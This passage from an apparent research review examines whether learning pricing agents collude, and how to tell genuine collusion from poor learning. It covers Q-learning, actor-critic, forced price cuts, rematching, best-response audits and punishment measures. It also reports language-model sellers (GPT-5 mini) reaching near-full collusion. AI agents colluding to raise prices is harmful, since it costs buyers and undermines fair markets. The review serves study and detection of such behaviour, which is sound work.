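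However, an index above 1 should be impossible if the upper benchmark is the full-cartel profit. The benchmarks fit only the version in which the cheapest seller gets every buyer. When buyers spread out across sellers, 1.01 is not an equilibrium price. If three sellers charge 1.01 and one of them raises its price to 1.50, it keeps a fifth of the buyers and earns 0.50 instead of 0.01 on each. Its profit rises from about 0.3 to 10 even if the others stay at 1.01.

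The paper's examples imply that the lowest price determines how many buyers come to the market, with 99 buyers at 1.01 and 50 at 1.50. Under that rule, three sellers in the spreading version have a one-round equilibrium with prices of about 1.39, 1.58 and 1.58. The average price is 1.52, and the joint profit of about 31 gives an index of 1.24. Purely selfish sellers could therefore produce both the prices above 1.50 and the index above 1. They would not need to see each other's prices, which may be why hiding prices made so little difference.

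The list of actions creates another problem. A seller does not choose a price directly but one of seven steps: −2, −0.14, −0.01, 0, 0.01, 0.14 or 2. The paper gives the new price as

new price = ln(1 + e^(old price + step)).

This formula keeps prices positive but also pushes them up. From 1.50, a step of 0 leads to 1.70 and a step of −0.14 to 1.59, while −2 leads to 0.47. No available step leaves a price between 1 and 2 unchanged, so sellers can stay in this range only by letting their prices climb and then cutting them sharply. Schlechtinger and colleagues observed this sawtooth pattern and considered it a possible sign of collaboration. If their program uses the formula as printed, the pattern follows from the available steps.

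The version in which the cheapest seller gets every buyer offers better evidence. The researchers describe rounds in which two sellers charge about 2 and sell nothing, while the third charges about 1.50 and takes the whole profit of 25. All three would gain if they took turns being the cheapest. But profits were lower and more variable in this version. Each seller's total profit per episode would show whether they shared the sales, which the average over sellers cannot.

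Schlechtinger's dissertation extended the simulation to 15 sellers, to sellers that joined after 3,000 or 6,000 episodes, and to lists of 21, 51 and 71 steps. *By Fair Means or Foul* reports that such changes increased profits and did not prevent high prices. A longer list might include a step of about −0.25, which would let a seller hold its price at 1.50, so the higher profits could come from better control over prices. All the tests with longer lists used PPO with rivals' prices hidden. None of these changes corrects the competitive benchmark in the versions where buyers spread out, so high prices there remain weak evidence of collusion.

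### Faster learning with neural networks

Tabular Q-learning is slow because each experience updates only one entry in the table. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used Calvano and colleagues' market with soft actor-critic, a method that uses one neural network to choose prices and another to estimate their value. An experience at one price also changes the estimates for nearby prices. The method rewards some randomness in the policy, so the sellers keep exploring, and they can explore more where they are less certain. The sellers could set any price within the original range, and they maximised average profit without discounting.

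Frick ran 100 sessions of 50,000 periods. At the end, the index ranged from 0.10 to 0.60, with a mean of about 0.30. In 36% of tests on the trained sellers, a single price cut was not profitable. Frick compares the 50,000 periods with about a million for tabular Q-learning. If prices change every hour, 50,000 periods take about six years and a million take more than a century.

The true difference in speed may be smaller, because Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule alone requires 100,000 periods without change, twice the length of Frick's sessions, and their sellers began to raise prices long before they met it. The faster sellers also scored much lower. Their mean index was 0.30, while two sellers choosing prices at random would score about 0.5.

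Frick found that prices rose even faster with PPO, which reached an index above 0.80 in about 5,000 periods. The PPO sellers charged high prices whatever their rivals did, so a competitor could have exploited them. A researcher who measures only the time until prices rise would rank PPO as the quickest to collude, even though its policies contained no punishments.

### Effects of the grid, the number of sellers and the algorithm

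The table lists the index values from the experiments whose benchmarks fit the game. A dash means the researchers did not test that number of sellers or bidders.

| Learner and choices | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular Q-learning, 15 prices | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.56 | – |
| Soft actor-critic, continuous prices | 0.30 | 0.25 | Lower, no figure | – |
| UCB, two bids | 0.58 | – | – | 0.43 |
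| Other four learners, two bids | 0.03–0.16 | – | – | 0.01–0.02 |

The index falls as sellers are added, whichever algorithm they use. In tabular Q-learning, part of the fall happens because learning gets harder. The table grows from 3,375 entries with two sellers to about 50,000 with three and over 750,000 with four, but the amount of exploration was kept the same. When Calvano and colleagues let three sellers explore more, the index rose to about 0.75. The number of sellers therefore still matters, but seems to matter less than the first row suggests.

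Changing the algorithm has a larger effect. In the two-bid auction, with the same payoffs, the index was 0.03 with epsilon-greedy and 0.58 with UCB. In the logit market, soft actor-critic and PPO also gave very different results. An index from one algorithm is therefore a poor guide to how another will behave in the same market.

The evidence on finer grids is weaker. Prices stayed above the competitive level when Frick replaced the 15 prices with a continuous range, but Frick also changed the algorithm and the sellers' objective, so the lower index cannot be attributed to the grid. A direct test would train one algorithm in the logit market with 2, 15 and 50 prices, giving it enough exploration each time to learn the larger table.

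### Comparison with three-player zero-sum games

The two families of test game differ in who bears the loss and in what can be mistaken for collusion.

| | Pricing and bidding games | Three-player zero-sum games |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses | Buyers, who follow a fixed rule | The outsider, who may learn to respond |
| Average score of all players | Can rise with collusion | Always 0 |
| Competitive play | Usually a fixed price or bid | Often a random choice of moves |
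| Common false sign of collusion | Sellers fail to learn that undercutting pays | A pair profits from the outsider's mistakes |

Pricing games are better than rock-paper-scissors for measuring how much a whole group gains by collusion and whether threats sustain it, because undercutting a cartel is profitable in the short run. In rock-paper-scissors, a member of a colluding pair may have no profitable way to deviate in a particular round, so its loyalty in that round is weak evidence about whether threats sustain the collusion. Prices also have an order, which gives sellers an obvious direction in which to coordinate, while a pair playing rock-paper-scissors must agree on a pattern because the moves have no order.

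A pricing game with a fixed demand formula can't show whether buyers, the victims of collusion, would learn to defend themselves. It also can't test how colluders choose partners if every seller can join the cartel. Three-player zero-sum games can test both. In these games, poor learning also can't raise every player's score at once, the way it can raise every seller's profit in a market.

A pricing game with three or more sellers can produce two kinds of collusion. All the sellers may gain at the buyers' expense, or a group of sellers may take sales from the rest. Averaging results over sellers can hide which kind occurred.

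## Telling collusion from poor learning

Agents that have learned badly can produce high prices or lopsided scores without colluding, and some researchers choose small games partly to avoid this. Schlechtinger and colleagues chose rock-paper-scissors partly because multi-agent learning tends to perform poorly, which they wrote that their game counteracts through its "defined equilibrium/local optimum". They did not test this claim, for instance by training the same networks on a larger game or on one without a known equilibrium.

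Their phrase also groups a known equilibrium with a local optimum, although the two affect learning very differently. A known equilibrium gives the researcher a standard for judging the agents, while a local optimum is where agents get stuck. The researchers kept learning rates low to avoid local optima, which they attribute to the direct link between action and reward. By their own account, then, the game's simplicity caused some of the poor learning.

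### What a small game supplies

A small game makes one part of learning easier. Every round ends with a reward, so, unlike the agents in Gifting, an agent doesn't have to work out which of many earlier moves earned it.

The other advantages of a small game are for the researcher, who knows what competent play should earn, can compute the best response to any fixed opponents, and can run the game hundreds of times. This makes bad learning easier to detect but does not prevent it. The agents do not know the equilibrium, and Q-learning does not lead them towards it. Even in Odd One Out, which has only two moves, Hughes and colleagues' analysis showed learners moving away from the equilibrium.

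### How learning fails in a small game

An agent's environment changes whenever another agent learns. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, point out that Q-learning is misspecified for games because it estimates the value of an agent's own actions, while payoffs also depend on what the others do. In three-player rock-paper-scissors, paper earns 2 if both rivals play rock and −1 if both play scissors. A single estimate for paper averages these payoffs by how often the agent has recently met them, so it goes out of date when the rivals change how they play. Frick notes that no general result guarantees that learning agents in a pricing game reach a Nash equilibrium, or even a stable and useful policy.

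Early luck can also lock agents into one move. Suppose three agents without memory play rock-paper-scissors, with a learning rate of 0.1, no weight on future rewards and all estimates starting at 0. While exploring, they happen to play these six rounds:

| Round | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scissors | Rock | Rock |
| 2 | Rock | Scissors | Rock |
| 3 | Rock | Rock | Scissors |
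| 4 | Paper | Paper | Rock |
| 5 | Paper | Rock | Paper |
| 6 | Rock | Paper | Paper |

Every agent now has an estimate of 0.095 for paper, about −0.01 for rock and −0.1 for scissors. If exploration ends here, all three play paper and tie. Each tie moves the estimate for paper closer to 0 but never below it, so they keep tying for the rest of the run, although any of them could earn 2 by switching to scissors. A high count of ties in rock-paper-scissors could therefore come from lock-in as well as from deliberate restraint. A single exploratory play of scissors would break the pattern by raising that agent's estimate for scissors to 0.11.

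An agent could also fail to keep playing the equilibrium even if all its estimates were correct. At the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, every move is worth 0. An agent that picks the move with the highest estimate, and picks at random among ties, would play the equilibrium only until its first win or loss. That result would change the estimate for the move it had just played, so it would then choose only that move after a win, or only the other two after a loss. This problem does not arise in most pricing games, where the competitive policy is a fixed price.

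If exploration continues, agents that learn at the same time can keep changing strategies in response to each other. Suppose three agents all play paper. One discovers scissors, the others respond with rock, and the first then does better with paper. Each change helps the agent that makes it, but the group never settles. A pure equilibrium doesn't necessarily prevent this. Banchio and Mantegazza found chaotic dynamics for some settings in their approximation of a prisoner's dilemma, even though defecting is always the better move there.

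### Cooperation between agents that cannot punish

In that prisoner's dilemma, two agents each start a round with 2 dollars and either invest the money in a shared pool (cooperate) or keep it (defect). The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the agents split it equally. With g = 1.8, the payoffs are:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3.6, 3.6 | 1.8, 3.8 |
| A defects | 3.8, 1.8 | 2, 2 |

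Defecting earns 0.2 more whatever the other agent does. Suppose both agents are Q-learners without memory, each with a two-entry table. Neither can base its move on the last round, so neither can punish a defection.

Let the discount factor be 0.9 and the learning rate 0.05. After a long period of cooperation, A's estimate for cooperating is about 3.6/(1 − 0.9) = 36. Suppose its estimate for defecting is only 30, left over from an earlier period in which both agents defected. When A tries defecting once, the target is 3.8 + 0.9 × 36 = 36.2, and the estimate for defecting rises by 0.05 × 6.2 = 0.31. If B keeps cooperating, A needs 67 such trials before its estimate for defecting is the higher one. An agent that picks at random in 10% of rounds defects by chance in 5% of all rounds, so this takes about 1,300 rounds. If exploration ends sooner, both agents cooperate forever.

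Now suppose exploration continues until A's estimate for defecting is slightly higher than its estimate for cooperating, while B's is still slightly lower. The table shows the next three rounds without further exploration. It lists each agent's estimates before each round, first for cooperating and then for defecting.

| Round | A's estimates | B's estimates | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.00, 36.01 | 36.00, 35.95 | A defects, B cooperates |
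| 2 | 36.00, 36.02 | 35.91, 35.95 | Both defect |
| 3 | 36.00, 35.94 | 35.91, 35.87 | Both cooperate |

B defects in round 2 only because a bad result has lowered its estimate for cooperating. Mutual defection then lowers both agents' estimates for defecting, while their estimates for cooperating stay the same because neither agent is updating them. Someone who saw only the moves would see a betrayal, one round of retaliation and a return to cooperation.

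Banchio and Mantegazza call this link between the agents' estimates spontaneous coupling. In their simulations with 10% exploration, agents learned to defect when g was low. At higher values of g, they mostly cooperated, with occasional spells of defection.

They also analysed a continuous-time approximation in which both agents start with the same estimates. The agents always end up preferring to defect if their exploration rate is at least

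1 − √((2 − g)/g).

For g = 1.8 this is 2/3, so the agents would have to choose at random in two rounds out of three. With less exploration, the starting estimates determine whether the agents settle on defection or on a mixture in which they prefer to cooperate at least half the time. With g = 1.8 and 10% exploration, the formula for this mixture implies that they prefer to cooperate about 99% of the time.

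### Starting estimates and exploration

In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) tested how starting estimates and exploration affect prices. They call high prices genuine collusion when a scheme of rewards and punishments sustains them, and spurious collusion when they persist because the agents miss a chance to earn more. In their market, two sellers of identical products have a unit cost of 1, buyers pay up to 2, and each seller chooses among 15 prices.

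Some sellers explored by starting with optimistic estimates, higher than anything they could earn. Each price earned less than expected, so the seller tried the others until its estimates matched its experience. Other sellers began with neutral estimates and chose prices at random, less and less often as training went on. Without memory, optimistic sellers ended up charging far more than cost. Sellers that explored at random almost always reached the lowest price above cost, about 1.07.

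Optimistic estimates work well when the environment is stable. In a game, the rival is also trying out prices, so a seller may reject a low price because of what the rival happened to charge then. Once the estimates have settled, nothing prompts the seller to try that price again.

Random exploration can also fail if it fades too quickly. In *Collusion by mistake*, Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) analysed memoryless Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma. The agents never learn to defect if at some point both value cooperating more than defecting and exploration then declines too fast. If exploration stays constant and learning goes on forever, they do not end up cooperating. Abada and Lambin (2020) had already suggested that imperfect exploration might cause high prices among agents that operate batteries.

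Xu and Zhao (2024) proved in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* that if memoryless agents keep exploring at a small constant rate, only the competitive outcome is stable in the long run. The proof covers a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma and simple price competition. Their result seems to contradict Banchio and Mantegazza, whose agents kept cooperating while exploring in 10% of rounds. The explanation may be that cooperation takes a long time to break down. Banchio and Mantegazza's approximation makes each learning step vanishingly small, which removes the rare runs of luck that eventually end cooperation. Real agents take larger steps, but Xu and Zhao found that the time until cooperation ends grows faster than exponentially as the discount factor rises.

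Exploration causes much of this delay. The Q-learning target includes the seller's highest current estimate, so a seller that tries a nearly worthless price while that estimate is high records a high value for that price too. The sellers later undercut each other down to this price, earn less than they estimated, and jump back to higher prices. Each cycle lowers the inflated estimates, but further exploration raises them again. When Xu and Zhao stopped at least one seller from exploring unprofitable prices, the sellers reached the competitive price in a manageable time.

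How agents explore also matters. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), Dolgopolov studied memoryless agents that explore a move less often the worse they expect it to be. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can survive among such agents as experimentation becomes rare, but only if they learn fast enough.

### Updating all the estimates at once

Spontaneous coupling depends on agents updating only the action they just took. In synchronous learning, an agent updates every action after every round, using the payoff each would have earned. This is easy in a small game because the researcher can calculate the payoffs of the actions not taken.

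In the prisoner's dilemma above, write G for an agent's estimate for defecting minus its estimate for cooperating. Both targets contain the same future value, and the rewards always differ by 0.2, so each round changes G as follows:

G ← G + 0.05 (0.2 − G)

G starts at 30 − 36 = −6 and approaches 0.2 whatever the other agent does. It becomes positive after 67 rounds, compared with about 1,300 for the agent that had to wait for chance trials, and stays positive. The agents then defect and do not return to cooperation. Banchio and Mantegazza proved a similar result for a wider class of algorithms that update all actions at the same speed. Xu and Zhao showed that in their games, collusion between memoryless agents cannot persist under synchronous learning, even without exploration.

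Calvano and colleagues point out that synchronous learners need information about the market to calculate what other prices would have earned, so they don't learn from experience alone. The researcher also has to decide what the learners assume about their rivals. In earlier simulations by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, the learners assumed that rivals would price competitively. This assumption made collusion harder to learn, but Calvano and colleagues report that genuine collusion still emerged where it was feasible.

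### Evidence that some collusion is genuine

Most of these results concern agents without memory, which cannot collude by threatening each other. The results show that high prices can arise by mistake, but not that they always do. Calvano and colleagues tested sellers that explored at random and remembered the last round. These sellers priced competitively when they gave little weight to future profits. When they gave future profits enough weight, they earned more than 80% of monopoly profits and punished price cuts.

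This is what we would expect from genuine collusion, but high prices at high discount factors are not decisive on their own, because Xu and Zhao found that a high discount factor also slows the correction of mistakes. The comparison with memoryless sellers is therefore stronger evidence, as is the same team's earlier finding that in about half of sessions each seller's policy was a best reply to the other's along the path of play.

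In *Less than meets the eye* (2024), Lambin argues that the high prices and the punishments both come from agents experimenting at the same time and from the inertia of their learning, and that neither causes the other. The example with two memoryless agents shows how this could happen, since they went through what looked like a punishment without being able to threaten one. However, B responded in that example only because it was still learning. If a trained seller punishes a price cut after learning has stopped, the punishment must be part of its policy, however it got there.

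Raising the exploration rate does not show whether agents are colluding or have learned poorly, either. Abada and colleagues trained Q-learners that remembered one round in a quantity-setting market, using final exploration rates of 0.1%, 1% and 10%. More exploration led to less cooperation, which they read as evidence that the cooperation was a mistake. But Frick notes that agents cannot learn to collude against a rival that prices at random, because such a rival does not punish anything. More exploration may therefore prevent genuine collusion as well as correct mistakes.

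Theoretical work gives some support to the view that Q-learners with memory can really collude. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) gives a theoretical basis for collusion between Q-learners trained by self-play. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) studies agents that remember one round and keep exploring and learning at constant rates. The stability of the game's equilibria predicts how often these agents charge high prices, which would be surprising if high prices were only accidents.

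*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, by Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, shows that high prices can occur in equilibrium even without threats. A researcher who finds no punishment must therefore check whether any agent could have earned more by changing its strategy before concluding that the agents learned poorly.

### Control conditions

The table lists four controls, the explanation that each can rule out, and a problem that it can miss.

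| Control | Explanation it can rule out | Problem it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Several learning rates and random seeds | One lucky run or one unusual setting | A bias that all the runs share |
| An outsider that plays at random | The pair profits from a learning outsider's mistakes | The pair is predictable and would lose to a capable outsider |
| Agents without memory | High prices arise even when threats are impossible | Mistakes that occur only in larger tables |
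| A newly trained best response | The agents are missing a profitable move | The new agent has also learned badly |

Repeated runs show how much results vary by chance, but they don't remove the bias from optimistic starting estimates, which would push prices up in all of a thousand sessions. Studies also need to test a wide range of learning rates. Schlechtinger and colleagues tested three rates that spanned only a factor of ten. Xu and Zhao found that at high discount factors, the time memoryless agents need to reach the competitive outcome falls, then rises, then falls again as the learning rate increases. Their model doesn't cover deep Q-networks, but their finding is a reason not to assume that results from three neighbouring rates hold for other rates.

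A random outsider in rock-paper-scissors can also help reveal errors in the program or the scoring. No pair can take more than 50 points per 300 rounds from it on average, so a clearly higher average over many episodes would point to such an error.

Removing the agents' memory also makes the game easier to learn. With 15 prices, a memoryless seller has a table of 15 entries to fill, while a seller that remembers one round has 3,375. Calvano and colleagues' paper gives an exploration schedule that amounts to about 2,500 random choices per run. If they used it for both kinds of seller, that is about 167 choices per entry in the small table but less than one per entry in the large table. Their sellers with memory and a low discount factor are a useful second control because they have the large table. But a low discount factor speeds up learning, so neither control would reveal a mistake that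 occurs only with both a large table and a high discount factor.

A stricter control would keep the table and the discount factor but show each seller prices from an unrelated session instead of its own market. The sellers would face as many states as before, but neither could detect a price cut and punish it, so any high prices that remained could not depend on threats.

The best-response control is the most direct check for mistakes. The researcher fixes every policy except one, then replaces that one with a newly trained agent or with the best policy computed from the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma above, each agent earns 3.6 per round whether both always cooperate or both play tit-for-tat. The best response to an agent that always cooperates is to defect, which earns 3.8, so the original agent was missing a gain of 5.6%. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best response to tit-for-tat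 is to keep cooperating, because defecting loses more in later rounds than it gains immediately.

Computing the best response is safer than training an agent to find it, because the trained agent may also miss the profitable move. The size of the missed gain also matters. In Frick's simulations, when punishments did not support high prices, sellers could typically gain only hundredths of a percent by deviating, so their mistake was much smaller than that of the agents that tied with paper forever.

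### When agents choose how to learn

In simulations by Abada and colleagues, agents using an actor-critic method, the type that Frick used, did not cooperate with one another. They also consistently earned more than Q-learners when competing against them. A firm whose Q-learner cooperates by mistake therefore has a reason to replace it. Abada and colleagues suggest that firms may be colluding by choosing to keep overly simple algorithms.

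Firms can also profit from learning slowly. Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026), in *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, studied gradient learners that always eventually reach the competitive price. If undercutting gains more against a low-price rival than against a high-price one, a seller that lowers its price faster makes its rival lower its price faster too. In their example, a seller whose rival learns at rate 1 does best by learning at a rate of about 0.91. If undercutting gains at least as much against a high-price rival, faster learning is always better.

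In the two-price market analysed earlier, undercutting gains about 3 against a high price and about 10.5 against a low one, so slow learning could be profitable there. An outside observer would see high prices slowly disappear, as they would if the programs were just poor learners, even though the firms had chosen slow learning to keep prices high for longer.

*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* asks more generally whether collusion survives when each seller chooses a trained policy and a way of adapting it. The study treats this choice as a game of its own, called a meta-game. For Q-learning, it works as follows:

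1. Pairs of Q-learners train in 500 separate sessions of a logit market with 15 prices, which gives 1,000 policies.
2. The researchers measure how much each policy earns with its training partner and against a computed best response.
3. They sort policies into three groups. "Less colluding" policies earn little with their partners. "Colluding" policies earn a lot with their partners but do badly against a best response. "Robust colluding" policies do well against both.
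4. They combine the groups, and a fourth group of randomly initialised policies, with fast or slow learning rates. This gives ten options.
5. Policies that did not train together play each other for 10,000 rounds, about three months if prices change every 15 minutes.
6. The average profits form a payoff table, and the researchers look for its Nash equilibria.

Two familiar strategies for the prisoner's dilemma show the difference between the groups. An agent that always cooperates does well with a cooperative partner, but an opponent that plays a best response will exploit it. Tit-for-tat does well against both the cooperative partner and the best-responding opponent.

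Collusion persisted when both sellers had a unit cost of 1. In one equilibrium, both sellers chose a colluding policy with a fast learning rate of 0.5 and reached a collusion index of about 0.7. In another, they mixed several options and reached about 0.5. Randomly initialised policies also reached about 0.65 against each other, but most of the trained policies exploited them, so no seller would choose them in equilibrium.

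By definition, the policies in the equilibrium with an index of 0.7 are the ones that do badly against a best response if they stay fixed. Fast learning probably protects them. A seller that loses sales to a cheaper rival soon lowers its estimate for the high price and stops charging it, much as agent B did in the prisoner's dilemma. This could deter undercutting even though the researchers found no credible threats in the trained policies. A test that switches learning off would miss such deterrence.

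Collusion weakened when the researchers changed the conditions. Lower starting estimates reduced collusion and moved sellers towards robust policies. Limiting the run to 3,000 rounds also moved sellers towards robust policies. When one seller's cost was 1 and the other's was 0.8, the lower-cost seller mostly chose a less collusive policy, and collusion did not persist. The study contrasts this with the index of 0.76 that Calvano and colleagues found at a larger cost difference, with both sellers using the same learning settings. That high index may have depended on the researchers choosing the settings for both sellers.

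The researchers also tested UCB, extended so that each seller could respond to the last round's prices. It colluded more than Q-learning but was easier to exploit. When they added a randomly initialised Q-learner to the options, the Q-learner became part of the equilibrium.

For the language model tests, they used GPT-5 mini, four prices and 50 rounds. In both pure equilibria, the models' prompts included a history of play with a robust colluding partner, and the models came close to full collusion. A model without a history usually charged the competitive price unless the game started at high prices. As with Q-learners, the starting point strongly affected whether collusion appeared.

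In an equilibrium of the meta-game, no firm can earn more by switching to another option on the researchers' list. The Q-learning list had ten options and left out the actor-critic methods that beat Q-learners in Abada and colleagues' simulations. The study therefore shows that collusion can persist when firms choose among Q-learning policies, but not that a firm free to use any algorithm would choose one of them.

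## Experiments on policies after training

High prices alone don't show whether sellers avoid undercutting because retaliation deters them or because they never learned that undercutting is profitable. To find out, researchers freeze the trained policies by switching off learning and exploration, change one thing, and record how the agents respond. Any retaliation must then be part of the policies, unlike that of the two memoryless agents in the prisoner's dilemma.

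### Forcing a price cut

The standard experiment is the forced deviation. It works as follows:

1. Two frozen sellers play until their prices settle.
2. The researcher overrides seller A's price for one round, usually with the price that would earn A the most in that round.
3. A's own policy takes over again, and the researcher records both prices until they settle.
4. For each round, the researcher takes A's profit and subtracts what A would have earned without the override, then discounts the differences and adds them up.

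The prices in this example are invented, but they follow the average pattern that Calvano and colleagues observed. The profits come from their demand formula with 100 potential buyers.

| Round | A's price | B's price | A's profit | Change in A's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.78 | 1.78 | 32.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.62 (forced) | 1.78 | 35.5 | +3.2 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 1.54 | 24.6 | −7.7 |
| 3 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 27.9 | −4.4 |
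| 4 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 30.4 | −1.9 |
| 5 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 32.3 | 0 |

With a discount factor of 0.95, the changes add up to about −9.7 (3.2 − 0.95 × 7.7 − 0.90 × 4.4 − 0.86 × 1.9). A would have gained 3.2 if both sellers had charged 1.78 again from round 2.

Calvano and colleagues ran this experiment on 1,000 trained pairs, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When both sellers had settled at 1.78, a cut lowered the deviating seller's discounted profit by 3–4% on average. The rival's next price was about 1.54, however large the cut had been. Prices usually recovered within five to seven rounds. After a small cut, both sellers then charged even less than the forced price. Calvano and colleagues argued that this further drop is consistent with punishment but not with a system drifting back to its resting point.

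Frick repeated the experiment with soft actor-critic sellers. When a price cut was unprofitable, the rival punished it for one round and prices then gradually recovered. Of these unprofitable cuts, 83% stayed unprofitable when the seller repeated them for five rounds. When a cut was profitable, the gain was tiny, but Frick averages gains over 100 rounds, so a seller that gained 20% in one round and met no punishment would show a gain of only 0.2%. The tiny gains therefore don't show how much a seller could earn by undercutting permanently.

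### Changing the partner

A forced deviation tests a policy only against the partner it trained with. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, also tested policies against new partners. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners for 2 million steps each in Calvano and colleagues' market with 15 prices. They then froze the Q-tables and made 2,000 random pairings of sellers from different runs.

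Sellers had an average collusion index of 0.669 with their training partners and 0.134 with sellers they had not trained with. This index is based on prices rather than profits. If both sellers always charged the price corresponding to the first average, about 1.78, an index based on profits would be about 0.87, and at the price corresponding to the second, about 1.53, it would be about 0.22.

When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched sellers whose original pairs had settled on the same price, the index was still only 0.138, so different price expectations alone don't explain the failure. They conclude that each pair maintains a convention that neither seller carries to a new partner. This result doesn't show whether the convention includes threats, because a seller with a real punishment rule might treat a new partner's unfamiliar prices as deviations and punish them, which would also lower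 prices.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite an earlier rematching experiment by Eschenbaum and colleagues, who used 20 prices. There, too, sellers with frozen policies returned to competitive prices on average when matched with new partners. But when each seller saw only its own last price, collusion carried over to new partners. These sellers couldn't detect a rival's price cut, so their high prices could not have depended on the threat of punishing one.

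Rematched sellers recover if they can learn again. Calvano and colleagues rematched their sellers with learning on and exploration off. The profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then rose quickly, settling somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original training time. Turning exploration back on restored the original level. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that recovery took tens of thousands of rounds, and a firm would lose profit during them.

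### The dispute over deterrence

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also repeated the forced cut and got the same result as Calvano and colleagues, though what the result means is disputed. The cut was unprofitable in 946 of the 1,024 pairs (92%). On the scale of the table above, the deviating seller gained an average of 3.5 in the first round and lost 20.8 afterwards.

One objection is that the response is not specific to undercutting. When the researchers forced a seller to raise its price to the full-cartel level, the rival also cut its own price in 960 pairs, to about 1.51 on average. Prices then returned to where they had been. In 914 pairs, all 225 possible states led to the same final prices or cycle, so prices would have returned after any disturbance. Even pairs of random tables returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time, in about 14 rounds, compared with 99% of the time and about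 5 rounds for trained pairs.

Calvano and colleagues had found much the same thing, with every state leading back to the usual prices in 92% of sessions. They read it as a sign that sellers restart cooperation after any deviation. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) interprets a similar pattern as a learned punishment scheme, because prices pass through a low-price state on their way back. The pattern fits both readings. A punishment scheme may also respond to price rises, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge, and a forgiving one has to lead back to high prices. The return of prices is therefore evidence neither for nor against punishment.

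The more serious objection is that a single cut may be the wrong deviation to test. In a forced deviation, A returns to its own policy after one round. A better plan might continue differently. Suppose that in the example above, B's table also contains these two entries:

- If A charged 1.70 and B charged 1.54 in the last round, B charges 1.89.
- If A charged 1.66 and B charged 1.89 in the last round, B charges 1.89 again.

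A can then cut to 1.62, charge 1.70 in round 2, and charge 1.66 from then on. Compared with staying at 1.78, it gains 3.2 in round 1, loses 10.4 in round 2, and gains 7.6 in every later round. The discounted gain is about 130, or 20% of the 646 that A would earn at 1.78. If A cuts once and then returns to its usual policy, it still loses 9.7, because that policy charges 1.58 in round 2 and never reaches the states where A can exploit B.

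Lopes de Moraes and De Losso computed each seller's best plan against its partner's frozen policy. Fixing one policy leaves a problem with one decision-maker and 225 states, which can be solved exactly. The best plan increased discounted profit by 17.5% on average, and both sellers were already playing a best response in only one of the 1,024 pairs. The researchers conclude that the punishment deters only naive deviations, and that collusion survives because sellers never try the profitable ones. This resembles collusion by mistake, except that these sellers remember the last round and could have learned to punish, which the researchers confirmed by writing working punishment rules into tables of the same size.

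Calvano and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that even a very smart opponent could hardly exploit the trained policies, since these were close to best responses along the path of play. Training may explain part of the difference. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs under Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%.

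The rest may come from how each team measured a seller's missed profit. As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso understand it, Calvano and colleagues measured how much a seller could gain by changing one move and then returning to its own policy. If a seller makes such an improvement every round, the total can reach 20 times the average improvement at a discount factor of 0.95, so 0.9% per round is enough for a gain of about 17.5%. Calvano and colleagues reported an average loss of 1.8% over all 225 states, which is large enough to allow such a gain. Running both calculations on the same tables would settle the question, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso have published theirs.

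The two readings also concern different opponents. A programmer who knew the rival's policy could apparently profit by undercutting it, so the punishment does not deter an optimiser. But a Q-learner that explores usually changes one move and then returns to its policy, and this kind of deviation loses money. Punishment could therefore discourage learners from undercutting during training even if the finished policies are easy to exploit.

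Two of the audit's other tests are less informative about deterrence. When sellers played a scripted opponent that cooperated until undercut and then charged the competitive price forever, 77% undercut it within four rounds. This shows that they didn't recognise an unfamiliar threat, but they could still make threats themselves. The sellers' responses were also only weakly related to the most profitable one-round replies. But punishing a rival can reduce the punisher's own profit, so a punishment need not look like a profitable reply.

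Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the exploitable policies to fading exploration, which leaves most of the table barely trained. In support, they report that with the same amount of training, the price index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.23 with 200. They take the 0.23 as a sign that prices remain above the competitive level even on a fine grid. However, the index calculated from the demand formula is also 0.23 for sellers that have learned nothing and charge whatever earns most against a rival that prices at random. Calvano and colleagues' sellers start with estimates of what each price earns against such a rival. If the 200-price sellers started the same way, they may hardly have begun to learn, because their table has 8 million entries, four times the number of training steps.

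### Measuring and removing punishment

A threat works only if carrying it out changes what the punisher does. If B charges the same price after a cooperative round as after an undercut, A loses nothing later by undercutting. Sivachandran and Paleja turned this observation into a measurement. They compare B's action probabilities after A has cooperated with those after A has defected, using the total variation distance:

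TV = ½ Σ |P(action after cooperation) − P(action after defection)|

The sum runs over all of B's actions. The distance is 0 if B's action probabilities are the same in both cases, and 1 if B never takes the same action in both. Suppose there are two prices and B copies A's last price, except in 10% of rounds, when it chooses at random. B then charges the high price with probability 0.95 after A charged the high price, and with probability 0.05 after A undercut. The distance is ½(|0.95 − 0.05| + |0.05 − 0.95|) = 0.90. If B always charged the high price, the distance would be 0.

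Sivachandran and Paleja proved that a self-enforcing penal code cannot have an arbitrarily small distance. The argument has three steps:

1. A seller facing punishment can always carry on as if it were still cooperating, so its best reply to the punishment is at least as good as that.
2. If it does carry on, any loss comes entirely from the change in the punisher's action probabilities.
3. That loss per round cannot exceed the distance multiplied by the gap between the seller's highest and lowest possible payoffs.

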